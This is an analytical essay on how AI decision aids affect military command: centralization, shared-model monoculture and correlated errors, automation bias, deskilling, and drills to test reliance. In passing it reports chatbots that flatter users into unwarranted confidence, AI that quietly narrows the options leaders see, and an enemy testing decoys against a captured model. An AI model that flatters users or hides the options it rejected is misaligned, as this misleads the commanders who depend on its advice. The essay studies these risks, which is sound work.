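Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) provides an economic model for this question, though it was built for companies. People at the bottom of an organization meet both common and rare problems. They can learn to solve a problem or ask someone else, and both take time and effort. It is usually most efficient to teach them to handle the common problems and to keep a few experts higher up for the rare ones, since one expert can help many people. People at the bottom solve more problems themselves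 when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, but they learn less and ask more when communication becomes easier.

In a made-up example, a platoon leader meets 100 problems in a week. Asking headquarters takes her 20 minutes, because she has to describe the situation and wait for an answer, so she solves a problem herself whenever that takes less time. She solves 60 of the problems this way and sends the other 40 to headquarters. Headquarters can answer 120 questions a week, enough for three such platoons.

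With a good AI decision aid that identifies vehicles, searches manuals and checks her plans for errors, she solves problems faster, and 85 of them now take less than 20 minutes. She sends the other 15 up to headquarters, which could then support eight platoons.

Suppose she keeps the tool, but asking headquarters now takes five minutes instead of 20 because headquarters already has her video and software drafts the question. She then solves a problem herself only if she can do it in less than five minutes. Even with the tool, she can solve only 50 of the 100 that quickly, so she sends up the other 50, ten more than before she had any AI. If each answer also takes headquarters a quarter of the time it used to, the staff can handle 480 questions and support nine platoons.

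| | Cost of asking | Problems she solves | Problems she sends up | Platoons headquarters can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 minutes | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| Good tool | 20 minutes | 85 | 15 | 8 |
| Good tool and cheap link | 5 minutes | 50 | 50 | 9 |

As the last column shows, an army that removes a layer of command hasn't necessarily delegated anything, because a headquarters can supervise more units either when they need less help or when help is easier to give. The model also explains how Albanese and Lieutenant Colonel McDonald can reach opposite conclusions about a picture that every echelon shares. Such a picture tells the platoon leader more and saves her from describing her situation to headquarters, so it makes it easier both to solve problems herself and to get help.

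Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen tested the idea on American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Software that gave plant managers and workers better information was correlated with more autonomy for them, while internal networks that made communication easier were correlated with less. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on battalions. It is still better evidence than the Harvard Business School study that Nextgov cites, which found that chief executives became more involved in daily business between 1986 and 2006. Personal computers spread during roughly the same period, but they both supply information and carry messages, so the overlap in timing can't separate the effect of better information from that of easier communication.

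By the model's standard, nothing is wrong with the bottom row. Every problem there takes five minutes at most, so the platoon leader and her headquarters both save time. Any argument that the bottom row is bad for an army must rest on something the model leaves out.

One thing this leaves out is the enemy. In a company, the time a call takes is fairly stable, but in war an opponent can make a five-minute call impossible at the worst moment. The call itself may also be dangerous. CEPA, a Washington think tank, draws the lesson from the war in Ukraine that an enemy finds command posts to strike mainly through their radio and network traffic. If asking a question can draw artillery fire, the platoon leader should weigh that risk when deciding whether to ask. If she has spent a year in the bottom row, she will also have had little practice at the problems that took her between five and 20 minutes.

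Garicano's model also leaves out the general who gives orders that nobody asked for. Information goes up in the model because someone below needs help, but in Singer's stories the senior officer is already watching. He steps in because he is responsible, or curious, or misses being in the field. Even if an excellent AI decision aid lets a platoon leader solve 85 problems out of 100, a colonel may still solve them for her.

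### Which way a given system pushes

Until now, a general's limited time protected his subordinates from him. While Singer's four-star general spent two hours on one compound, he left every other unit alone. AI weakens this protection in a way that the telegraph and the drone never did, because software can monitor fifty feeds and alert the general when something happens. Much then depends on which events trigger an alert. If the software alerts him whenever a unit departs from the plan, it automates the process Corrado describes, and the captain who moves to the ford will trigger an alert by doing what mission command requires. An alert that the enemy is about to cross the river would inform the general of a threat to his intent without reporting on the captain.

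It also matters where the model runs. A decision aid that runs on the platoon leader's own device makes information easier for her to get, even when the link to headquarters fails. One that runs only on a distant server makes her dependent on the same connection that headquarters uses to supervise her. A system that sends her video up but doesn't send the battalion's plans down makes it easier for headquarters to correct her than to inform her. The software also needs a default for when headquarters is silent. If her screen shows an action as "awaiting approval", the designer has chosen detailed command, even if her orders call for mission command.

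*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats centralization as a matter of degree that depends on the echelon, the type of AI and the commander's choice. Large central models suit intelligence and campaign planning at the top, and small embedded ones suit units in contact with the enemy. A force might centralize to begin a complicated operation, delegate as it becomes chaotic, and centralize again for a decisive blow. The article also cites a French Army observation that some "centralising digital tools" can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

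The paper argues that command culture matters most, and that Western armies, with their tradition of delegation, are well placed to use AI to empower subordinates. The survey figures and complaints from American officers make that view of Western armies look optimistic. China is better evidence that culture matters. Researchers told Breaking Defense that some Chinese military writers want to use technology to push authority down to the lowest levels. But the Chinese army belongs to the Communist Party, has strengthened its political commissars, and lists its junior officers' trouble with uncertainty among its main weaknesses. Leaders who doubt their junior officers have a reason to give the same technology to senior commanders instead.

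### Keeping headquarters out

INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, has published an argument that exaggerated fear of micromanagement has done serious damage. According to this argument, the fear made senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan reluctant to impose tactics that had worked in one brigade on the commanders of others, so good methods didn't spread. This is a serious objection to simply banning intervention, because a headquarters that can compare ten brigades knows something that none of them knows alone. A good remedy lets headquarters use that knowledge but stops commanders from intervening merely because they can see what their subordinates are doing.

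Some proposals would settle who has authority before the fighting starts. Captain Elizabeth McLamb (2020), in another of the papers that the U.S. Army summarizes, wants senior commanders to delegate authorities explicitly, because with an advanced network they will always be tempted to take control. Yoon would go further and organize forces to operate semi-autonomously from the start. Air University's *Lessons Learned Futures Forged* proposes changes to Air Force and joint doctrine that would give commanders the authorities they need for distributed control. Taiwan has put the idea into effect. Its Defense Ministry revealed in December 2025 that if China attacks suddenly, all units are to carry out their combat missions "without waiting for orders", The Washington Times (2025) reported. When authority is delegated this way, a subordinate doesn't have to guess whether he may act. A general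 could still take the authority back in mid-battle, but he would have to do so openly.

Others would limit what reaches headquarters. Kott suggests that when communications are scarce, AI could hold back surveillance video, which uses a lot of capacity, and keep the link free for short updates on targets. He offers this as a way to save bandwidth, but it would also stop the tactical general from watching the video. CEPA wants commanders to lead by intent and keep communication to a minimum, and predicts that those who can't stop transmitting will not survive. Limits on feeds work even on an officer who has no self-restraint, but they also withhold video from officers who would have used it well, for instance to send help.

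Singer puts his hope in the officers themselves and wants military schools to teach them "enlightened control", meaning giving subordinates just enough guidance to decide for themselves. Milley asked leaders to accept a certain amount of failure. Nextgov considers that hard to do in practice, and the career pressures on American officers suggest that Nextgov is right.

Training addresses the subordinate's half of the problem. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick McLaughlin (2025), also among the Army's summaries, warns against using AI as a crutch and wants units to deliberately inject chaos into their exercises, so that commanders and subordinates learn to trust each other when the plan fails. An obvious way to do this is to cut the data links without notice. The captain then has to decide, the battalion commander has to tolerate not knowing what is happening, and both find out afterwards how well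 it went. How often units do this probably matters more than how realistic it is, because a company that is cut off for only two days a year will mostly learn to wait for the live feed to come back.

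## Does one shared AI model centralize judgment even when authority stays spread out?

An army could keep headquarters out of the captain's decisions and still centralize judgment. Suppose the battalion commander delegates the decision at the river, has no video feed and stays off the radio. The captain decides alone, but first he asks the AI model on his device what the enemy is doing. If every other captain along the river asks the same model, they all still have the authority to decide, but much of their thinking comes from that model.

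Captain Theo Lipsky, an instructor at West Point, made this argument in 2025 for the academy's Modern War Institute.

### Lipsky's argument

Lipsky begins with Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer in besieged Sevastopol in 1854 and later wrote about command in *War and Peace*. Tolstoy thought that battles depended on countless small causes that no general could see. The generals in his fiction hallucinate, finding patterns where there are none and taking credit for accidents. The leader closest to the fight has the best chance of noticing the small causes, so Lipsky reads Tolstoy as arguing for mission command. AI seems to offer another solution, because software can collect far more small facts than a general can.

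Lipsky doubts that it will work, mainly because an AI-enabled command system will probably spread one model across the whole force, and that model amounts to "one mind, but not many minds". Each leader who hands analysis to the model centralizes judgment a little more, even if no general wants this, and does so inside an imperfect model instead of at the top of the command.

Lipsky also thinks a language model is a poor source of shared judgment. Language models find patterns and extend them, which he compares to Napoleon's belief that the usual rules of war would hold in Russia. They produce false information and tend to give a confident answer when the right one is "I don't know." A model might fit incomplete reports to a familiar pattern, fill in the gaps and predict an enemy move that a sergeant can see isn't happening. Lipsky fears that leaders will accept the prediction anyway because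 of automation bias.

Lipsky admits that human commanders make all these mistakes too. He replies that people no longer credit any general with Napoleon's supposed genius, but do credit AI with something like it. A better reply, which follows from his main point, is that when an officer imagines an enemy patrol, the mistake affects his unit and perhaps its neighbours, whereas a model's mistake can appear on every screen in the army at once.

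Lipsky would use AI mostly for frequent, structured tasks, such as forecasting when a battalion will need fuel, and give it only a small part in tactical planning and analysis of the enemy. He would also train officers to work without it and to catch its errors.

### What a good model would cost

The U.S. Army wants mission command to produce not only faster decisions but also "subordinate ingenuity", which a shared model can reduce even when its advice is sound. Lipsky says that if mission command existed only to speed up decisions by getting junior leaders to think like the higher commander, a shared model would make it obsolete without doing any harm.

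Suppose three captains are each guarding a ford, and the same model tells all of them to cover the crossing with fire from the nearest high ground. The advice is good, but an enemy who has met this defense at one ford knows what to expect at the other two. Without the model, one captain might have chosen the same defense, another might have flooded the approach by opening a sluice upstream, and the third might have chosen a worse plan. The worse plan would have harmed the army, but the army would also have learned about using the sluice.

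Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a general form of this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a paper mainly about hiring. An organization that makes every decision with one algorithm tends to favour familiar options, so it learns less about uncertain ones that might be better. The loss is hard to notice because no single decision looks wrong. A War on the Rocks article on campaign planning describes a similar problem. AI makes it quick to produce a coherent plan, but the plan's tidy structure can hide the fact that nobody has made some of the choices.

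Hill and Niemi's warning about variation still applies. When three companies must cross a river together at noon, the army doesn't want each company to choose its own method.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose the enemy stages a deception and ten commanders judge it independently, each with a 0.2 probability of being fooled. On average two are fooled, but the probability that all ten are is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

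If all ten instead always follow the same model, which misreads the deception with probability 0.1, the average number of errors halves. But whenever the model is wrong, all ten are wrong, so they all fail together one time in ten, about a million times as often as before.

Suppose ten commanders share a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and each independently overrides it in 30% of those cases. All ten fail only when the model is wrong and nobody overrides it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.3%.

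| | Average number who fall for it | At least one does | Five or more do | All ten do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent commanders | 2 | 89% | 3.3% | 0.00001% |
| Ten commanders with a shared blind spot | 2 | 84% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| One model, always followed | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One model, overridden 30% of the time when wrong | 0.7 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

The overrides help less than the last column suggests. When the model is wrong, at least one commander nearly always overrides it, but usually half or more still follow it. The calculation also assumes that nobody overrides the model when it is right. If commanders did that more than about 3% of the time, they would make more errors on average than if they had always followed the model.

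The result depends most on the assumption that commanders are fooled independently, which is also the least realistic assumption because a good deception exploits what a whole army expects to see. In the second row of the table, one deception in twenty is assumed to be good enough to fool each commander with probability 0.9, while the rest are weaker, so that the average stays at two. All ten then fail 1.7% of the time. The shared model is still worse by that measure, but by a factor of six instead of a million.

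Whether total failure is the right thing to worry about depends on the operation. An army should care a great deal about always having at least one alert commander if that commander can warn the other nine. If the enemy needs only a single gap in the line, the first column of percentages matters more, and by that measure the shared model is far safer. Lipsky's argument is strongest where one unit's good judgment can make up for another's bad judgment.

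An enemy can also exploit a shared model. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model of hiring in which gaming an evaluation works best when there is only one. An enemy who captured a device with the army's AI model on it could try out decoys until one worked, then use that decoy everywhere.

A battalion commander has little reason to prevent this, because adopting the model halves his own risk of error. Hedden and Raghavan report a similar, earlier result about two firms that are hiring. Each firm does better by using a shared, more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, they hire worse people overall than if each had used its own algorithm.

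### How often models make the same mistake

An army could buy several models instead of one, but that helps only if they fail on different problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

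Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An army that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the gap is legitimate, because a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but the result shows that having 20 firms choose separately can do little to protect applicants from being rejected by all of them.

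Forecasting is closer to a commander's problem, since nobody has the answer yet. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the errors of six models, four versions of Claude and two of Qwen, on prediction-market questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.42 for events before the end of their training data and 0.62 for later events. Even between Claude and Qwen models, it rose from 0.32 to 0.53. The models' errors were more alike on events they had not seen, so a second model may be less likely to catch what the first one misses in a new kind of war.

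These figures come from exams, résumés and markets rather than battles, and many of the models are no longer the best available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models as judges of other models' work, notes that the strongest models make few errors, so estimates of how often they err together are less certain.

### Do they also have the same ideas?

Shared errors are a poor measure for problems that call for ingenuity, because those problems have many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. It then compared the answers using numerical representations of their meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Two models from the same family gave an identical motto for a self-help page.

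*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure exaggerates the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. A smaller effect remains after allowing for this, since pairs of answers in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had a proper sample of human answers as a baseline.

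*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics problems and essay feedback written by people with those written by models. The models' work was 78% more alike in wording and 51% more alike in meaning than the people's, and it drew on a narrower range of teaching methods.

The best reply to Lipsky is that armies already standardize thought on purpose. Officers attend the same schools, follow the same planning steps and read the same manuals. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people also make correlated errors. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive applicants. The fair comparison is therefore between a shared model and officers who already think somewhat alike.

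But officers seem to keep more of their differences than models do, if Hill and Niemi are right about how differently officers act on the same intent. Doctrine also leaves more for a captain to work out than a model does. A captain defending a ford can learn the general approach from a manual, but he still has to decide where to put the machine gun, which a model could tell him.

### Local data and mixed models

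Even a single model gives different answers to different questions. If a captain tells it that he hears engines to the north, it has information that no other captain has provided, and its answer may change. Local reports like this make judgment less centralized when the model would otherwise lack information. They help less when the model misinterprets what it receives, because ten videos of the same type of decoy can produce the same mistake ten times. They also help less when the whole force shares a common picture, since everyone's model then starts from the same data.

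Asking for variety helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, such as by telling the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Tan and colleagues got mostly superficial variation from such prompts. Changing the language does not solve the problem either. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports similarly uniform answers across 23 models and 13 languages. War on the Rocks suggests asking the software for several competing ways to frame a campaign and having planners find where each one fails. That at least leaves people to choose the framing and come up with some of the ideas.

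The US military has recently widened its choice of models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, the GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, attracted more than 1.7 million users, and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. The Department of Defense wants to avoid depending on one supplier, which is a different aim from getting varied judgment. The new versions handle only unclassified work, though for ChatGPT that includes planning.

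Letting the models vote does not reliably help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually agreed on the same wrong answer and could outvote it. Mixing works better when buyers choose models for their differences. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group of models from different families, averaging 72% accuracy, gets a question right that a group averaging 81% gets wrong. The stronger group fails because nearly all its GPT models make the same error.

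Hedden and Raghavan propose combining many independent judgments into one shared assessment. In their simulations of hiring, firms that averaged their separate estimates of 1,000 candidates chose better people than firms that each relied on their own estimate, and both did better than firms that shared a single estimate. A battalion could do something similar by collecting its captains' readings of the enemy before showing anyone the model's. But this takes time and working radios, and the captains have to form their readings independently. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that market forces limit the harm, because firms that gain from independent information will look for it. That argument doesn't apply to a company commander, who can't switch to another command system.

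Using different AI systems also carries risks. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports a concern among NATO officials that member states' AI systems use different confidence thresholds and operating rules, so allies may interpret the same data differently. Two battalions that disagree about whether a column is hostile could be in more danger than two that make the same mistake.

### Lipsky's complaints in 2026

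Lipsky was writing about the models of 2025, and some of his technical complaints have held up better than others. He was right that models would continue to make things up. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tests how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 recommend software packages that don't exist, and its title fairly summarizes the trend.

The forecasting results partly support his claim about patterns but not his claim about overconfidence. On events after their training data ended, the models' errors fit hedging towards base rates, meaning how often such events usually happen. This extends past patterns cautiously, but it could still mislead a commander, because an enemy planning a surprise will try to do something unusual.

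His claim that models are severely limited on novel problems is now too strong in general, since models have improved a great deal, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. In the deception example, a model that erred 1% of the time instead of 10% would be a far better adviser than any of the ten commanders, but if all ten always followed it, they would still fail together one time in a hundred.

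## Does relying on AI weaken subordinates' judgment and initiative?

A shared model does the most harm when commanders always follow it, so the harm depends largely on how readily an officer will overrule a machine. AI decision aids could weaken a subordinate's judgment in four ways.

Suppose the captain who finds the bridge already down has an AI aid on a handheld device. Automation bias might lead him to trust its map, which shows nothing at the ford, over the engines he can hear there. The aid might offer him three courses of action (guard the wreck, wait or withdraw), and he might pick the best one without noticing that going to the ford isn't on the list. Or he may have relied on the aid for so long that he can no longer read the ground without it. Finally, he might read the situation correctly and still do what the aid recommends, because the device keeps a record and he would have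 to explain why he ignored it.

Researchers have measured automation bias in experiments, and there is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. It is plausible that AI also narrows the options officers consider and makes them reluctant to depart from a recorded recommendation, but no one appears to have measured either effect in officers.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge each one friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly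 tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was highest, at 25%, for people with somewhat more background and lowest, at 16%, for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If soldiers show the same pattern, a one-day introduction to AI might make them more likely to defer to it.

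But the curve compares different people and doesn't follow anyone as they learn. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly, so few were near its far end. The curve includes changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so some of the fall at the end could come from knowledgeable people ignoring good advice.

People with less skill at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. An officer who loses skill may therefore also become more likely to accept wrong AI advice.

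In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The AI figures below come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer by eye.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
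| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last row probably overstates how often people refuse good advice. The study's trial count roughly equals the number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes rounds where the AI agreed with the person. If so, someone who was right and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

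Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain why they did better, though they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the public had more reason to take advice, because their practice scores were little better than guessing, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in common use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing makes no real difference, which is hard to accept in a study of how people respond to AI.

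The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. This counts against Captain Lipsky's claim that people defer to AI because they think of it as more than human. It also means an army can mislead its officers by describing a tool too favorably. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures that have soldiers trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could do damage even if no individual soldier is biased.

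These experiments may understate the problem in the field. All the participants answered before seeing any advice, so they had a view of their own to defend, unlike a captain who opens the device first. The experiments also couldn't test what happens when the machine gives no advice, as when the captain's map shows nothing at the ford.

A more accurate aid can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an aid is wrong ten times in 100 and the captain catches six of the errors, so four get through. If the Army replaces it with one that is wrong once in 100 and he stops checking, only one error gets through, but he no longer catches any.

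### Loss of skill and effort

Unlike automation bias, which affects decisions made with the aid, skill loss shows up when the aid is missing. The best evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined the work of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool.

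Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be trivial or severe. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the season or the mix of patients might explain some of the difference.

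An endoscopist looking for a small growth on video does much the same work as an analyst looking for a vehicle in drone footage, so the Polish result is a reasonable warning for people who use AI to detect targets. It is weaker evidence about the captain's decision to leave the bridge, because he has to weigh the purpose of his order against the risk to the battalion's plan.

The endoscopists were already experienced when the tool arrived, but a lieutenant who has an AI aid from the first day of training may never acquire the skill it supports. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial that looks for both learning and skill loss among endoscopists with different levels of experience. An army could use the same design to gather its own evidence on officers.

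Users of language models may also put less effort into judging what they read. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argues that the debate about autonomous weapons hides a deeper danger, that language models will weaken the US military's ability to tell fact from fiction. It reports research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which users spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied even on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The article also cites a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default manner left people more confident but no closer to the truth.

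The Princeton result complicates the idea that AI makes subordinates passive. If a chatbot tends to agree with its user, it will make a captain more confident in what he already wants to do, whether that is going to the ford or staying where he is. He might even show more initiative while his judgment gets worse.

Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon is keeping its users mentally sharp or monitoring how the tools affect them. A former senior official suggested the rush to deploy the models might be the reason. The article doesn't compare this danger with the harm autonomous weapons could do, so it hasn't shown which is greater. The best argument for its ranking is the number of people affected, since most users of GenAI.mil will never work with an autonomous weapon.

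Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly treats the judgment of people who use military AI as a central issue, alongside bias in the systems. Requiring a person to approve each decision gives little protection if that person no longer thinks the decisions through.

### Options the captain never sees

A learning page from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can "quietly shrink command choice by filtering options before leaders decide", so that leaders approve outcomes they never really examined. The page is a short teaching text and offers no data. The aircraft experiments can't test its claim either, because every picture had only two possible answers. The concern is still reasonable, because language models tend to offer a narrower range of ideas than people do.

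Human staffs also narrow a commander's options, because no commander has time to consider every plan. But he can ask his staff what they rejected and why. He can ask software the same question only if its designers made it keep the rejected options and show them on request.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, defend this kind of filtering. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse. They therefore want detailed data to flow up to headquarters while AI sends only short, relevant guidance down to the units in contact. They think this would sustain initiative because junior commanders could act without first sorting through everything the sensors collect.

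Matei and Reed open with a scene in which a Ukrainian intelligence officer, Captain Mykola Shevchenko, gets an alert about a suspected armored column. The software flags the location as a possible artillery staging point, and he requests a strike without needing the full video feeds. Matei and Reed present this as modern mission command. The captain quickly decides to strike, but the software has already selected the one thing he considers and suggested what it means. Nothing in the scene prompts him to ask what else the vehicles might be doing there.

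An army could run an inexpensive experiment to test whether AI-generated lists narrow the plans officers consider. It could give one group a tactical problem and an AI-generated list that leaves out the best plan, and give a second group the same problem without a list. It could then compare how many officers in each group come up with the best plan themselves.

### When advice becomes an order

The defence writer Paul Scharre calls a team in which a person directs machines a "centaur", after the creature with a man's head and torso and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, published in the Army War College's journal *Parameters*, expect many military teams to be "minotaurs" instead, after the creature with a bull's head and a man's body. In a minotaur team, the machine does the thinking and people carry out the physical work.

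Their argument starts with AI advancing faster than robotics. Software can already choose routes and rank targets, but robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun. A soldier's thinking is therefore easier to automate than the physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software assigning people items to fetch and showing where to find them.

In battle, an AI that combines many sensors may detect more than any soldier in the squad, so a soldier who overrules it could put himself and the people around him at risk. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that its advice will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". Soldiers in small units would then spend most of their time pursuing goals set by an AI.

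Sparrow and Henschke don't think armies should necessarily resist this. Minotaur teams might win battles and prevent soldiers from firing on their own side, and both are strong moral reasons to use them. They also admit their contrast is overdrawn, because a squad that takes its goals from an AI may still belong to a company whose human commander directs the AI.

The results from West Point count against the psychological part of the argument, since the cadets followed wrong AI advice only about one time in 12. But the AI in that experiment had no better view of the aircraft than they did. When a machine does have a better view than the soldier, following its advice is often sensible and isn't bias.

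Even sensible deference could damage mission command. Soldiers who get their goals from an AI may remain free to choose how to achieve them, but they would lose the habit of asking whether a goal still makes sense. The captain would wait at the bridge until his device gave him a new task, which is the opposite of disciplined initiative. Dash Dalrymple (2024), in one of the student papers that the U.S. Army summarizes, adds that human subordinates can refuse an unethical order, and that an army that hands decisions to AI loses this check.

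The institutional argument holds even if the captain has no bias. Suppose he and the aid disagree about where the enemy is, and one of them is right. If he overrides the aid and fails, he takes all the blame. If he follows it and fails, he takes only 30% of the blame, because he can point to the recommendation. A captain who wants only to avoid blame should override the aid when he is more than 77% sure he is right. At 70%, he will follow advice he thinks is probably wrong. If the blame were equal, he would override the aid whenever he was more than 50% sure.

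These figures are invented, and the size of the real effect is unknown. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Officers who fear that one mediocre evaluation could end their careers also have reason to choose the option that is easier to defend. But a record can also protect an officer. If he noted that he heard engines at the ford, an investigator can see why he ignored the screen.

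### The case for the tools

Unaided officers also make terrible mistakes, so a fair test must compare them with officers who use AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error in 2003, when two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. An automated decision aid made mistakes, and the organization's practice was to default to the automated settings. Training that only made soldiers more suspicious of machines might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*.

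The aircraft experiments also suggest that people can learn to use AI advice well. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But the experiments measured general knowledge of AI and skill at the task, not time spent with a particular tool. A soldier who works for a year with an aid that is nearly always right may mainly learn not to check it.

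A tool might also teach tactics. If the aid keeps pointing out fords, the captain may start looking for them himself, as he would with a good instructor. This seems most likely if he tries the problem first and the aid then shows him what he missed. Captain Nathanial Catt (2021), whose paper the Army also summarizes, wants subordinates to be able to ask a system why it reached a conclusion, so that officers can compare the answer with what they know. But Kahn and colleagues report that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs make people check the output independently.

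### Testing Lipsky's remedies

In his Modern War Institute article, Lipsky proposes that officers learn to write plans and direct their execution without AI before they use it. He compares this to training mortar crews with a plotting board as well as a ballistic computer. The aircraft experiments partly support his proposal, since people who were good at the task were harder to sway. But the Polish endoscopists had also learned their work before they used AI, and their unaided performance still seems to have declined within months.

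The same idea would apply on a smaller scale to each decision. An officer would note his own reading of the situation and at least one plan before opening the aid. He could then compare them with its answer, and would be more likely to notice if the ford was missing from its list. This takes a minute or two, which he may not have under fire.

Lipsky also wants officers to recertify their unaided skills regularly throughout their careers. If three months with an AI tool can weaken an experienced doctor's ability to spot problems unaided, a yearly test would reveal the loss but come too late to prevent it. Lipsky concedes that military courses are already overfull. A scheduled test also measures planning technique better than initiative, because an officer taking it knows that he has to think for himself, whereas in the field he has to notice that he should stop relying on the AI.

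His third proposal comes closer to addressing that problem. Between the world wars, George Marshall and Joseph Stilwell gave students at the Infantry School bad maps and sent them into the field. Lipsky wants the Army to do the same with models that hallucinate, and to grade leaders on whether they notice when the battlefield on the screen differs from the one in front of them.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) sets out a procedure for such exercises. In its military example, operators who watch for hostile activity receive analysis that they believe came from an AI and that contains deliberate mistakes. Their leaders see which mistakes the operators miss and decide whether the time the AI saves is worth the risk. If many operators miss the same kind of error, the leaders might require a checklist for reviewing the AI's analysis. The example is hypothetical,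 so it can't show whether the drills work.

Badly designed drills could teach soldiers to distrust every machine. If half of the recommendations in an exercise are bad, an officer who rejects all of them will never be fooled. In war, with an aid that is wrong once in 100 times, an officer with the same habit would reject 99 good recommendations to avoid one bad one. Graders should count the good recommendations officers reject as well as the bad ones they follow.

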